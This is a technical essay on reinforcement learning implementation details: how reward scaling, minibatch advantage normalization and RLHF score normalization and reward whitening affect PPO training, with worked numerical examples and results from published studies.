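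Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 steps and gamma is 0.99. The running discounted return R rises from 1 to 1.99 to 2.97 and levels off near 100. Its standard deviation over the episode is about 20. Dividing by that makes each reward about 0.05 and shrinks the return from the first step from about 100 to about 5. If the reward were 50 per step, the divisor would be about 1,000 and the scaled reward would still be 0.05.

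The divisor takes time to settle. On the tenth step it is 2.7, so the same reward of 1 becomes 0.37. It reaches 18 by step 100, peaks at about 26 near step 300, and then falls to 20. On the first step there is just one value of R and almost no spread, so the scaled reward is huge and only clipping limits it. Lagom, another reinforcement learning library, avoids this by leaving the first reward unscaled.

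The routine does not subtract a mean, because that can change the goal when episodes vary in length. In the example, subtracting the mean would turn every reward of 1 into 0. According to the GitHub reply, an agent whose rewards are all 1 wants to live, while one whose rewards are all 0 "doesn't care if it lives or dies". The same reply calls the clipping "a bit of a hack". A later ICLR Blog Track survey of the code found no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps.

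### A sum that looks backward

R adds up the rewards so far, discounting older ones more, while the return adds up the rewards still to come. The program uses past rewards because it has to scale each reward before the later ones are available. If the reward is constant, R and the return have the same standard deviation, because they take the same values in opposite order.

Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of R, the running discounted sum of past rewards, instead of that of the returns can make a large difference when rewards are rare. Suppose the only reward is 100, on the last of 1,000 steps. The returns climb gradually toward 100 as the end approaches, and their standard deviation is about 20. R is 0 for 999 steps and 100 for one, so its standard deviation is 3.2. The final reward is therefore scaled to about 32, then clipped to 10 or 5, depending on the limit.

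This assumes that R restarts at zero in each episode. The code in the 2018 discussion doesn't reset R, although the later library Stable Baselines does. Without a reset, the reward of 100 fades slowly from R over the next episode, so the standard deviation is near 20 after all and the scaled reward is about 5. With a steady reward, however, leaving out the reset does harm. R stays near 100 from the second episode on, so its standard deviation, which is the divisor, keeps shrinking. After ten episodes it has fallen from 20 to 7, and the scaled reward has nearly tripled even though the task and the policy haven't changed.

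Implementations of reward scaling still differ. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym toolkit, offers the same scaling without the final clip. Its version for a single environment discards the running sum when an episode ends in failure or success, but not when it hits a time limit. A developer of Stable-Baselines3 guessed in 2022 that the treatment of time limits "should not matter much". Gym computed the running sum incorrectly from version 0.25 until a fix in version 0.27. According to a comment in the current Gymnasium code, using the discounted sum instead of the reward "makes no sense" and remains only for backward compatibility, which contradicts the explanation given on GitHub in 2018.

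The discount factor in R should match the one PPO uses, but OpenAI's code for Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, scaled rewards with one of 0.99 and trained with one of 0.999. CleanRL's *Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG)* calls the mismatch "technically incorrect". With a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 steps, the largest scaled return would be about 32 with this mismatch, compared with 3.5 if both used 0.999.

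### The divisor drifts

As the policy improves, R grows and the divisor changes with it. Suppose the walking robot at first falls after 50 steps, and R restarts with each episode. The divisor is then about 11, and a reward of 1 becomes 0.09. Later the robot learns to stay up for all 1,000 steps. When half of all recorded steps come from full-length episodes, the divisor is about 38, and a reward of 1 becomes 0.03. This divisor is nearly twice what the full-length episodes alone would give, because the variance includes both the small values of R from early training and the large recent ones. As the early steps become a smaller share of the total, the divisor falls back toward 20.

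Changes in the scale barely alter the goal, because the routine divides by a single positive number at any moment, and late in training a new batch of data hardly changes that number. They affect the critic more, because predictions fitted to the old scale are wrong on the new one. Pop-Art, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, corrects the critic's last layer whenever its statistics change. VecNormalize makes no such correction, so the critic has to relearn. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scaling will be incorrect if the policy has changed recently or if the program has just created a new copy of the routine. Stable-Baselines3's developer regarded the drift as intended, since the scaling is meant "to evolve with the agent performance".

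### Does it help?

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) listed nine features of the Baselines code that the original PPO paper left out or barely described, including reward scaling and reward clipping. Because their computing power was limited, they tested every combination of only four: reward scaling, a special initialization of the networks, a learning rate that falls during training, and a limit on how far the critic's predictions can move in one update.

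The experiment covered all 16 combinations of four features, each switched on or off. For each combination, agents were trained on Humanoid and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, with five random seeds at each of several learning rates, and only the agents from the learning rate with the best average were kept. The remaining 80 agents per task were then split into those with a given feature and those without. Reward scaling, the initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three. This is good evidence for reward scaling, because the other features varied within both groups. But the experiment only compared the running scheme with no scaling, so it cannot show that the running standard deviation is a better divisor than any other. It also did not test reward clipping.

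The paper's best-known result compares standard PPO with PPO-M, a minimal version without the extra features. PPO scored 17% to 20% higher on three tasks, with each figure based on at least 80 agents. The same features also helped TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. On Humanoid, they raised its score from 586 to 1,030. On each task, adding the features changed the score more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. These comparisons add all the features at once, so none of the gains can be attributed to reward scaling alone.

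The appendix suggests that the choice of divisor is not critical. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned a version of PPO without ratio clipping, the best settings they found for Humanoid used the usual scaling based on R, but those for Walker2d and Hopper used scaling based on the rewards themselves.

In an appendix to a paper from the same year, Hsu and colleagues replaced the running divisor with a constant and got the same performance on MuJoCo tasks. Either kind of scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. The benefit therefore seems to come from having rewards of roughly the right size, and letting the divisor change during training adds no visible benefit on these tasks. The running scheme still saves the user from finding a constant for each new task.

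### Why a constant should matter

At first sight, multiplying rewards by a constant should have little effect on PPO for simulated robots. The standard code uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, so their losses do not compete for shared weights. If the critic's predictions scale with the rewards, Adam and advantage normalization cancel most of the factor.

But the critic's initial weights are random and don't depend on the rewards, so its first predictions are small whether returns are around 5 or around 5,000. Hsu and colleagues proposed that scaling works by bringing the rewards down to the size of these first predictions. Without scaling, the rewards dominate the early advantage estimates and the critic contributes almost nothing.

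To check, they plotted the distribution of normalized advantages over the first 100 steps of training, with and without scaling. As their hypothesis implied, the unscaled distributions were bumpy and the scaled ones smoother on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, the three tasks where scaling improved performance most. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since scaling could affect the early advantages and the final score through separate mechanisms. They left open whether better critic initialization could replace reward scaling.

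It is also slightly odd to want balance at the start, because an untrained critic's predictions are noise. A more important benefit may be that the critic learns small targets sooner. Adam's step size depends little on the scale of the gradients, so a critic whose targets are twenty times larger must change its predictions about twenty times as much at nearly the same rate.

In their settings, each batch had 2,000 steps, and the critic made ten passes over it in minibatches of 64, or about 310 updates. With the critic's learning rate of 0.00002, a weight can move by roughly 0.006 per batch. If the last layer has 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, as in the Baselines code, changes to that layer can shift the critic's output by at most about 0.4 per batch. In the walking example, the critic would need about 250 batches, half of the million-step run, to reach a return of 100, and about a dozen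 to reach the scaled return of 5.

This may also explain why scaling more than doubled scores for Hsu and colleagues, while the whole bundle of features added only about 20% for Engstrom and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues fixed the critic's learning rate at a very low value, with or without scaling. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best one separately for PPO and PPO-M, which does not scale rewards:

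| Task | PPO score | PPO-M score | PPO critic's learning rate | PPO-M critic's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

The search gave the critic with unscaled rewards a learning rate four times higher on Humanoid and 1.6 times higher on Hopper, as one would expect if its predictions had further to move. On Walker2d, it gave that critic a lower rate. The two versions differ in several other features, so this is only suggestive. Still, a critic with a learning rate of 0.0004 moves twenty times as fast as the one in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, and by the same rough calculation it could reach a return of 100 in about a dozen batches without any scaling.

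In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found that the benefit of normalization depends on the robot. Their method, ESPO, drops ratio clipping and instead stops updating on a batch once the policy has moved too far from the one that collected it. Switching off normalization of observations, rewards, or both had little effect on Ant, a four-legged robot, but a dramatic effect on Humanoid. Neither kind of normalization made results worse on any task, so they recommended using both.

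Their discussion does not separate the two kinds, so the large effect on Humanoid may come as much from observations as from rewards. They argued that observation size could not explain the difference between the robots, citing 29 numbers for Ant and 33 for Humanoid, but their table of tasks lists 111 and 376. ESPO's policy and critic also share most of their network, unlike those in the Baselines code for robots. Large rewards could therefore hurt the policy through the shared weights as well as through a slow critic, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

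## Advantage normalization in control tasks, 2017 to 2024

Reward scaling gives the critic targets of a manageable size. Most PPO programs also standardize the advantages just before updating the policy. Papers rarely discussed this second step, and Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, knew of none that both used and described it.

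For each advantage A in a minibatch, the program computes

(A − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in that minibatch, and ε is a tiny constant. In OpenAI's Baselines code, this happens after the program has estimated all the advantages and shuffled the steps into minibatches. The program shuffles again on every pass over the data, so the same step can get a different normalized advantage each time. The critic's targets do not change, because they equal the raw advantages plus the critic's earlier predictions, as the ICLR Blog Track post shows.

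### What the mean and the divisor do

Take a minibatch of four steps with advantages 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.35.

| Raw advantage | After subtracting the mean | After dividing as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.85 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.57 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.70 |

All four actions turned out better than the critic expected, but the update now pushes down the probability of three of them.

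Whether this is a mistake depends on how accurate the critic is. A policy's true advantages average zero in every state, so a mean of 0.4 suggests either that the critic's predictions are too low or that these four steps went unusually well. If the predictions are 0.4 too low everywhere, the subtraction corrects the error, and the first three actions were worse than usual. If the critic is right, the subtraction makes three good actions less likely in this update. Such errors average out over many minibatches, because subtracting the mean is almost like subtracting a constant baseline, which doesn't change the expected gradient. The difference is that the mean includes the advantage it is subtracted from, which shrinks the expected gradient by only 1/64 when the minibatch has 64 independent steps.

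Subtracting the mean is a harmless baseline only while the probability ratios stay inside the clipping interval, because PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. With the usual limits, an action with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio falls below 0.8. If earlier updates on the same batch have raised the third action's ratio to 1.25, the action would contribute no gradient with its raw advantage of 0.3. Subtracting the mean makes the advantage negative, at −0.28, so PPO lowers the action's probability.

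The division scales every advantage in the minibatch by the same factor, 2.8 in this example, so their order and relative distances stay the same. If the raw advantages had been a hundred times larger, the normalized values would have been identical. The divisor therefore affects only the size of the policy update, which Adam largely evens out, and the weight of the policy loss relative to any entropy bonus.

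Baselines gives the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 on Atari games. Maximizing normalized advantages plus 0.01 times the entropy is equivalent to maximizing raw advantages plus 0.01σ times the entropy. In the original units, the bonus therefore has a weight of 0.0035 in the example and 1 in a game whose advantages have a standard deviation of 100. Normalization keeps the bonus equally strong relative to the advantages, whatever the scale of the game's scores.

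### Small and erratic divisors

Normalizing advantages to a fixed standard deviation is less desirable once the policy is nearly optimal. Few actions are then much better or worse than the policy's usual choice, and most of the variation in the estimated advantages is noise. If their standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the unnormalized policy gradient is a hundred times smaller than before. Normalization multiplies the noise by a hundred, which keeps the updates as large as they were earlier. Without normalization, Adam would also restore the size of the updates, but only after thousands of them.

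*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the mean and standard deviation of a small minibatch can be noisy. This hardly matters if the advantages follow a bell curve, because a standard deviation estimated from 64 steps is typically off by about 9%. Rare, large advantages are a bigger problem. Suppose nearly all advantages are 0.1 or −0.1, but one step in 200 has an advantage of 10. About 73% of minibatches of 64 contain no such step, and their standard deviation is about 0.1. In a minibatch with one such step, the standard deviation is about 1.24, and dividing by it makes the ordinary advantages about a twelfth as large as in a minibatch with none. A minibatch of 8,192 steps contains about 41 large advantages, and its standard deviation usually stays within 10% of 0.71.

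The large advantage becomes 7.9 in the minibatch of 64. It would be about the same if its raw value were 10,000, because no normalized advantage in a minibatch of n steps can exceed the square root of n − 1. This limit protects the policy from a single extreme estimate, but it also makes rare successes count for much less, relative to ordinary steps, than the designer's rewards imply.

### Simulated robots

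Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that minibatch advantage normalization had little effect on PPO's performance with five MuJoCo robots. They trained three agents for each of 2,000 random configurations per robot, or 30,000 agents in total. The configurations varied in whether they normalized advantages, and also in the learning rate, the ratio clipping range, the limit on the gradient's norm, and whether they normalized the observations and the critic's targets. Each configuration's score was its median agent's average score over the course of training. The researchers then compared the 95th percentile of these scores with and without advantage normalization. This percentile is roughly the score one can expect from the best of 20 random configurations.

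In experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, advantage normalization made little difference to performance. Normalizing the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The team suspected that the scale of the targets matters because it changes how fast the critic learns, which would also explain much of the benefit of reward scaling.

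Advantage normalization could change little in this experiment. Adam cancels constant factors, the loss had no entropy bonus to balance against the advantages, and the agents with and without normalization could each use their own best learning rate. It is unclear whether the policy and critic losses competed over shared weights, because the list of default settings calls the networks shared but gives a separate size for each. The experiment does show that a tuned agent can do without normalization on these robots. All the study's other experiments ran without it.

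Hsu and colleagues got more varied results in the same year. In MuJoCo tests with ten runs per task, normalization raised PPO's scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. They interpreted the step as an adaptive step size for mirror descent, an optimization method that PPO approximates when it uses a KL penalty instead of ratio clipping. Each mirror descent update multiplies an action's probability by

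exp( η × advantage )

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Dividing the advantages by σ replaces the step size η with η/σ. If two actions in the same state have advantages 0.3 apart and η is 1, one update changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.35. With σ at 0.35 the factor is about 2.3, and with σ at 0.1 it is 20.

The paper's convergence theorem gives some support for letting the step size η depend on the size of the advantages. It requires η to be smaller than 1 divided by the largest possible advantage, so smaller advantages permit larger steps. However, the theorem covers the version with a KL penalty, and the standard deviation is only a rough guide to the largest advantage.

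Hsu and colleagues also tracked the standard deviation of the raw advantages during training. Depending on the task, it either fell quickly and leveled off or rose gradually. They concluded that normalization in effect anneals the step size. Annealing usually means lowering the step size over time, which fits the tasks where the standard deviation rises. Where it falls, η/σ grows, and the policy takes larger steps for the same advantage as training goes on. This difference might explain why normalization helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but they left that question to future work.

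### Navigation in unfamiliar houses

The clearest evidence that advantage normalization can be harmful comes from Wijmans, Essa and Batra. Their agents had to reach a given point, such as 5 meters ahead and 2 meters to the right, in a simulated house they had never seen. An agent could move forward 0.25 meters, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It had a color camera, a depth sensor or both, and always received its position and heading. Its reward at each step was the distance gained toward the goal minus 0.01, with a bonus for stopping at the goal.

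The experiment varied the sensors, the network, the PPO settings (two sets) and the collection of houses (Gibson or Matterport3D). Every combination was trained with and without minibatch normalization for 75 million steps, with five runs each. The smaller network was a three-layer design from Atari research, and the larger was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The table gives results for the second set of PPO settings, which had larger minibatches (384 steps) and looser ratio clipping. Scores are in SPL, which combines the success rate with the directness of the route and has a maximum of 100.

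| Network and sensors | Gibson, normalized | Gibson, not normalized | Matterport3D, normalized | Matterport3D, not normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, color | 11.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| Small, color and depth | 77.4 | 78.0 | 45.9 | 60.9 |
| Small, depth | 81.9 | 84.4 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| ResNet18, color | 68.0 | 68.4 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| ResNet18, color and depth | 80.5 | 80.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
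| ResNet18, depth | 83.9 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 66.9 |

With the small network, normalization lowered the average score in all twelve comparisons across both groups of settings, though some of the gaps are within the noise. The error margin on the 11.2 is about what one would see if one run had learned the task and the other four had scored zero, so it is not a typical result. With ResNet18, normalization raised some averages and lowered others, mostly by small amounts.

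Wijmans and colleagues tested two possible reasons why the small network did poorly with advantage normalization. Early in training, the advantages can be very small, so dividing by their standard deviation could produce sudden large gradients. Later, when the advantages are larger and more variable, a single minibatch might give poor estimates of their mean and standard deviation. They therefore tried a version that never divides by less than 1 and estimates both statistics with running averages. With the color camera on Gibson, this version raised the small network's SPL from 11.2 to 61.8, close to the 63.2 it scored without normalization. ResNet18 scored 66.4, about the same as before.

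They concluded that small divisors probably caused the early damage. They made both changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but the rewards make this explanation plausible. A step straight toward the goal earns only 0.24, so the advantages were probably well below 1 until the agent started reaching goals and collecting the bonus. The policy and critic also shared most of their network, so magnifying the policy's gradient reduced the critic's influence on the shared weights.

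Normalization could help early in training. In runs limited to one day on one GPU, it raised the SPL of ResNet18 with a color camera on Matterport3D from 19.4 to 24.3, but it lowered scores with a depth sensor. Wijmans and colleagues suggested that extra weight on the policy early in training speeds up initial progress but worsens the final result.

Neither cause explains why the performance of agents trained with normalization sometimes collapsed suddenly and recovered soon afterward, and the modified version did not prevent this. An earlier project, which trained similar agents for 2.5 billion steps, had dropped normalization because it made training unstable. Wijmans and colleagues recommended leaving normalization out for this kind of task.

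### How much data the statistics need

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) offer a better test of noisy statistics in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They wanted to shrink PPO's batches without changing how much the agent learns from a given number of steps. They experimented on 16 Procgen games with a variant of PPO that alternates between training the policy and giving the critic extra training. The largest batch came from 256 copies of a game, with 256 steps from each. They then reduced the number of copies by factors of four, down to one.

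When they made the batch c times smaller, they divided Adam's learning rate by the square root of c, among other adjustments. They also took the mean and variance of the advantages from running averages over c times as many batches, so that the statistics always covered the same number of steps. With all the adjustments, the final scores for the largest and smallest batches differed by only 0.052 on a normalized scale.

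Hilton and colleagues then left out one adjustment at a time. Without the longer averages, performance did not drop significantly until the batch had shrunk to 256 steps, where the gap grew by 0.224. Omitting the learning rate adjustment widened the gap by 0.709. Short averages hurt performance only in games where the estimated standard deviation varied by a factor of about ten or more. They advise monitoring this estimate and averaging over more batches if it varies that much. Every run normalized its advantages, so the comparison does not show whether normalizing is better than not normalizing.

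### Does it make tuning easier?

Supporters of normalization often argue that it spares users from tuning PPO separately for each task, because one learning rate and one entropy weight might suit many tasks if advantages are on the same scale. Adkins, Bowling and White tested this in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using five robots in Brax, a fast physics simulator. They tried 625 combinations of the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy weight and lambda, with 200 runs per combination on each robot.

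They defined sensitivity as the average score with the best settings for each task, minus the average score with the best single group of settings for all tasks. Suppose settings X score 1.0 on one task and 0.4 on another, while settings Y score 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning separately for each task gives an average of 0.95. Y is the best single choice, with an average of 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

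Minibatch normalization raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, which contradicts the idea that it reduces the benefit of tuning. The tuned score rose by more than the sensitivity did, so the best single choice of settings also scored higher with normalization than without. Someone who could not tune for each robot would therefore still have gained from it. Percentile scaling, the alternative from DreamerV3, raised sensitivity by more than it raised the tuned score, so the best single choice of settings scored lower with it than without.

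Differences in setup may explain why these gains didn't appear in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Adkins and colleagues used an entropy bonus and did not scale the rewards, so normalization had more to correct. But the tuned score already allowed a different entropy weight for each robot, from 0.001 to 10, so dividing by a constant should have added little. The benefit probably came largely from a divisor that changes during training. Percentile scaling also raised the tuned score, although it doesn't subtract the mean. The analysis excluded settings that made a method diverge in more than 10% of runs, so it provides little evidence on whether normalization prevents the worst failures.

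### What language model training inherited

The first RLHF systems, from 2019 onward, inherited minibatch normalization with the rest of the PPO code, before any of these experiments appeared. By 2022, when RLHF became common, there was good evidence that a tuned agent could do without normalization on simulated robots, and that tiny or erratic divisors could do harm. None of that evidence came from networks that had learned most of their skills before reinforcement learning, or from tasks where one score covers hundreds of actions.

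When the advantages of all tokens in a response depend largely on the same final score, a minibatch of 4,000 tokens from eight responses contains closer to eight independent results than 4,000. The mean and divisor used for normalization can then be much noisier than the number of tokens suggests. How much this matters in practice was still unclear in 2024, though *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalizing by minibatch, normalizing by group and not normalizing.

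## Score normalization and reward whitening in the first RLHF systems, 2019 to 2024

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used the PPO code written for games and robots to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on human judgments. The four tasks were continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarizing news articles and summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to give the picked response the highest score.

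The reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between the scores of the four responses, so adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. The spread of the scores is meaningful, because larger differences express more confidence about which response the labeler will pick. But the spread can change whenever the reward model changes, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained the model 19 times during PPO in the summarization runs with continuing data collection. They therefore normalized the scores to keep their scale consistent.

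### From a score to an advantage

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) walks through the code that OpenAI released. The program rescales three different quantities, in this order:

1. Score ← gain × reward model's output + bias.
2. Reward of each token ← −beta × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the initial model). The last token's reward also includes the score.
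3. Reward ← (reward − m)/s + m, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all per-token rewards in the minibatch.
4. Compute the advantages from these rewards and the critic's predictions.
5. Subtract the mean of the advantages in the minibatch and divide by their standard deviation.

Before and after training the reward model, the program samples responses from the initial model and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward model's outputs. It sets the gain to 1/σ and the bias to −μ/σ. A score of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the initial model's average, however much the policy has changed since.

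Suppose μ is 3 and σ is 2, so the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5. A response with a raw output of 7 then scores 2. If it has 50 tokens, each with a log-probability 0.1 higher under the policy than under the initial model, and beta is 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.01 per token. The first 49 tokens each have a reward of −0.01 and the last has 1.99, for a total of 1.5. If every response in the minibatch has these same token rewards, the mean m is 0.03 and the standard deviation s is 0.28. Step 3 then changes −0.01 to about −0.11 and 1.99 to about 7.03.

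Step 3 is reward whitening. The code calls the whitening function with shift_mean=False for rewards, which keeps their mean, and with shift_mean=True for advantages, which removes it. The option's name has caused confusion. Hugging Face's text says that True shifts the mean back, but the printed code does so with False. In the post's own test, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 have a mean of 1.6, and after whitening with False they run from 0.05 to 3.15, still with a mean of 1.6. A comment in AgentScope's *Source code for trinity.algorithm.utils*, from a later library, also states that False adds the original mean back.

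Whitening resembles VecNormalize, the reward scaling used for simulated robots. However, VecNormalize divides by the standard deviation of a discounted sum of rewards, while whitening divides by the standard deviation of single rewards. When nearly all the reward comes on the last of T tokens, the standard deviation of the per-token rewards is roughly the score divided by the square root of T. Whitening therefore makes the final reward roughly the square root of T, which is about 7 for 50 tokens and 32 for 1,000, so the critic's targets still depend on the length of the responses.

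The statistics were fairly reliable. For the two style tasks, each minibatch held 1,024 responses of 24 tokens, so it gave about a thousand independent results even if all the tokens in a response shared one score.

Normalizing the advantages probably mattered more here than Adam's insensitivity to gradient scale would suggest. Hugging Face replayed recorded data from OpenAI's program through TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam, with epsilon set to 0.00001 in both. TensorFlow's version applies the full epsilon from the start, while PyTorch's effective epsilon starts about 32 times smaller and grows. After two epochs, the policy had moved about six times as far with PyTorch's Adam, measured by approximate KL divergence. Many of the gradients must have been too small for Adam to cancel their scale, since such a small epsilon would otherwise have had little effect.

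### Choosing the zero point and the spread

For OpenAI's next summarization system, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the shift from the earlier score normalization, making the human-written reference summaries average 0, but mentions no rescaling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, did the same with the labelers' demonstrations, explaining that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's loss.

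One reason not to divide the summarization reward model's scores by their standard deviation is that doing so discards their unit. The model learned from pairs of summaries, and the difference between two scores is its estimate of the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. A one-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

If the scores are not divided by their standard deviation, however, the same beta has a different strength for each reward model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization system with openly available Pythia models in three sizes and used a beta of 0.05 for all three. The standard deviation of the scores on the validation data averaged 1.66 for the 1B reward model, 1.36 for the 2.8B and 1.91 for the 6.9B. Dividing beta by these values gives about 0.030, 0.037 and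 0.026, so the penalty, relative to the spread of the scores, was about 40% stronger for the 2.8B model than for the 6.9B. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar beta, 0.03, for Reddit posts with normalized scores, although the two groups measured the spread on different summaries.

Adding the same constant to every response's score does not change which policy is best, but it can affect training. In the 2019 code, the critic's output layer starts with zero weights, so its first predictions are 0. Scores that average 0 under the initial model therefore match those predictions on average from the first update. This fits Hsu and colleagues' explanation for reward scaling, that rewards should start out about the same size as the critic's predictions.

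The zero point also determines how a score set by hand compares with the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation with no period between its 16th and 24th tokens. With normalized scores, that is one standard deviation below the initial model's average, a clear penalty for most responses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 system likewise gave −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token. On that system's scale, −1 can be a fairly good score. In two of their examples, the largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to complete summaries from a model not yet trained with PPO, so an unfinished summary with a fixed −1 would have scored higher than both. The current trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, subtracts a penalty from the score of an unfinished response instead of replacing the score.

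### Before or after the KL penalty

Steps 1 and 3 of the 2019 program both divide by a standard deviation, but only step 1 changes the score's weight relative to the KL penalty. Suppose response A has a score of 4 and a total KL penalty of 1, and response B has a score of 2 and a total KL penalty of 0.2.

| Calculation | A | B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus charge | 3 | 1.8 | A |
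| Divide the score by 4, then subtract the charge | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| Subtract the charge, then divide by 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A |

Only the division before the penalty reverses the order, because it has the same effect as multiplying beta by 4.

Meta put the division before the penalty on purpose. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety score counts if the prompt is tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise the helpfulness score counts. Both are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the program first converts them to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit. It then whitens the result and subtracts the KL penalty:

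reward = whiten(log odds of the score) − beta × KL divergence.

Meta found the whitening important for stability and for balancing the score against the KL penalty. It set beta to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. These penalties are about three to six times weaker than the one in the 2020 summarization system. That system applied a beta of 0.05 to scores in raw log odds, which would be equivalent to around 0.03 for scores in standard deviations, based on the spreads Huang and colleagues measured.

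The formula does not specify which responses supply the mean and standard deviation. Whitening adjusts beta once if they come from a fixed set, but the effective beta drifts during training if they are recomputed for each new batch. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes standardizing scores with the statistics of each online batch. It cites Ziegler and colleagues for the idea, although their program calculated the gain and bias from the initial model's responses.

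For example, suppose beta is 0.1 and the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2 at the start of training. The effective beta in raw units is then 0.2. If the policy later settles on similar responses and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, a program using batch statistics has an effective beta of 0.05. The pull toward the reference model is then four times weaker, when the policy has probably already moved some way from it. With a fixed gain, the effective beta stays at 0.2.

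A normalized score does not guarantee a predictable outcome either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For the style tasks, they therefore let the program adjust beta to reach a target KL divergence, 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. After each batch it multiplies beta by

1 + 0.1 × e, where e = (KL − target)/target, cut to the interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

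This limits each adjustment to 2%. If the scores doubled, beta would also have to double to hold the policy at the same distance, which would take at least 35 batches. A run of two million responses has almost 2,000 batches, so the controller can compensate for a badly scaled score. The summarization runs used a fixed beta and depended more on normalization.

### A constant added to every token

Step 3 would leave the goal unchanged if it only divided the rewards by s. But it removes the mean before dividing and puts it back afterward at its original size, so the whitened reward is

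(r − m)/s + m = r/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The first term is ordinary scaling. The second is a constant that every token receives, and a constant per step changes the goal when episodes vary in length. Multiplying the whole expression by s, which does not affect which policy is best, gives

r + m(s − 1).

In the 50-token example, m is 0.03 and s is 0.28, so the constant is 0.03 × (−0.72) = −0.0216. This gives each token an unintended penalty of 0.0216, about twice its intended KL penalty of 0.01.

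One response in that minibatch gets the same score of 2 with only 30 tokens. Without whitening, its total is 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the 50-token responses, an advantage of 0.2 for being 20 tokens shorter. With the added penalty, the totals are about 1.05 and 0.42, and the advantage grows to 0.63. To make up for its length, a longer answer now needs a lead in reward model score about three times as large.

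The sign of the constant depends on the average reward, which depends on the zero point of the scores. The figures in the table are for a minibatch in which every response has 40 tokens and the same score, and they leave out the KL penalty.

| Score | m | s | Value of ten extra tokens, in score units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | 0.31 | +0.34 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.25 | +0.50 |

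All three rows could reflect the same preferences, with a different constant added to the reward model's scores. That constant was harmless before whitening, but with whitening it determines whether the policy gains by writing longer or shorter responses.

The constant can also change sign during a run. If human references score 0 and the initial model writes worse summaries, the average reward starts negative and whitening favors longer responses. Once the policy outscores the references, the average is positive and whitening favors shorter responses, unless scores rise enough to push s above 1. For 40-token responses with equal scores, that happens at a score of about 6.4.

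A critic reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. An accurate critic predicts the total penalty on the tokens still to come, so the penalty does not favor one word over another if both lead to the same expected length. But ending a response 20 tokens earlier than the critic predicted still avoids 20 per-token penalties, a total of 0.43 in the original example, and PPO reinforces the choice to end it. Advantage normalization does not fix this, because subtracting the same number from every token's advantage does not remove the difference between stopping and continuing.

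The problem disappears when responses have a fixed length. The 2019 code always samples the same number of tokens for a task, even after the model produces an end-of-text token, so every response receives the constant the same number of times. A new critic does not yet predict the constant, so in the 50-token example, with lambda at 0.95, the constant lowers the first token's advantage by about 1.4 and the last token's by less than 0.1. That difference depends only on a token's position, not on which token the policy chose, so it acts as a baseline and adds only noise.

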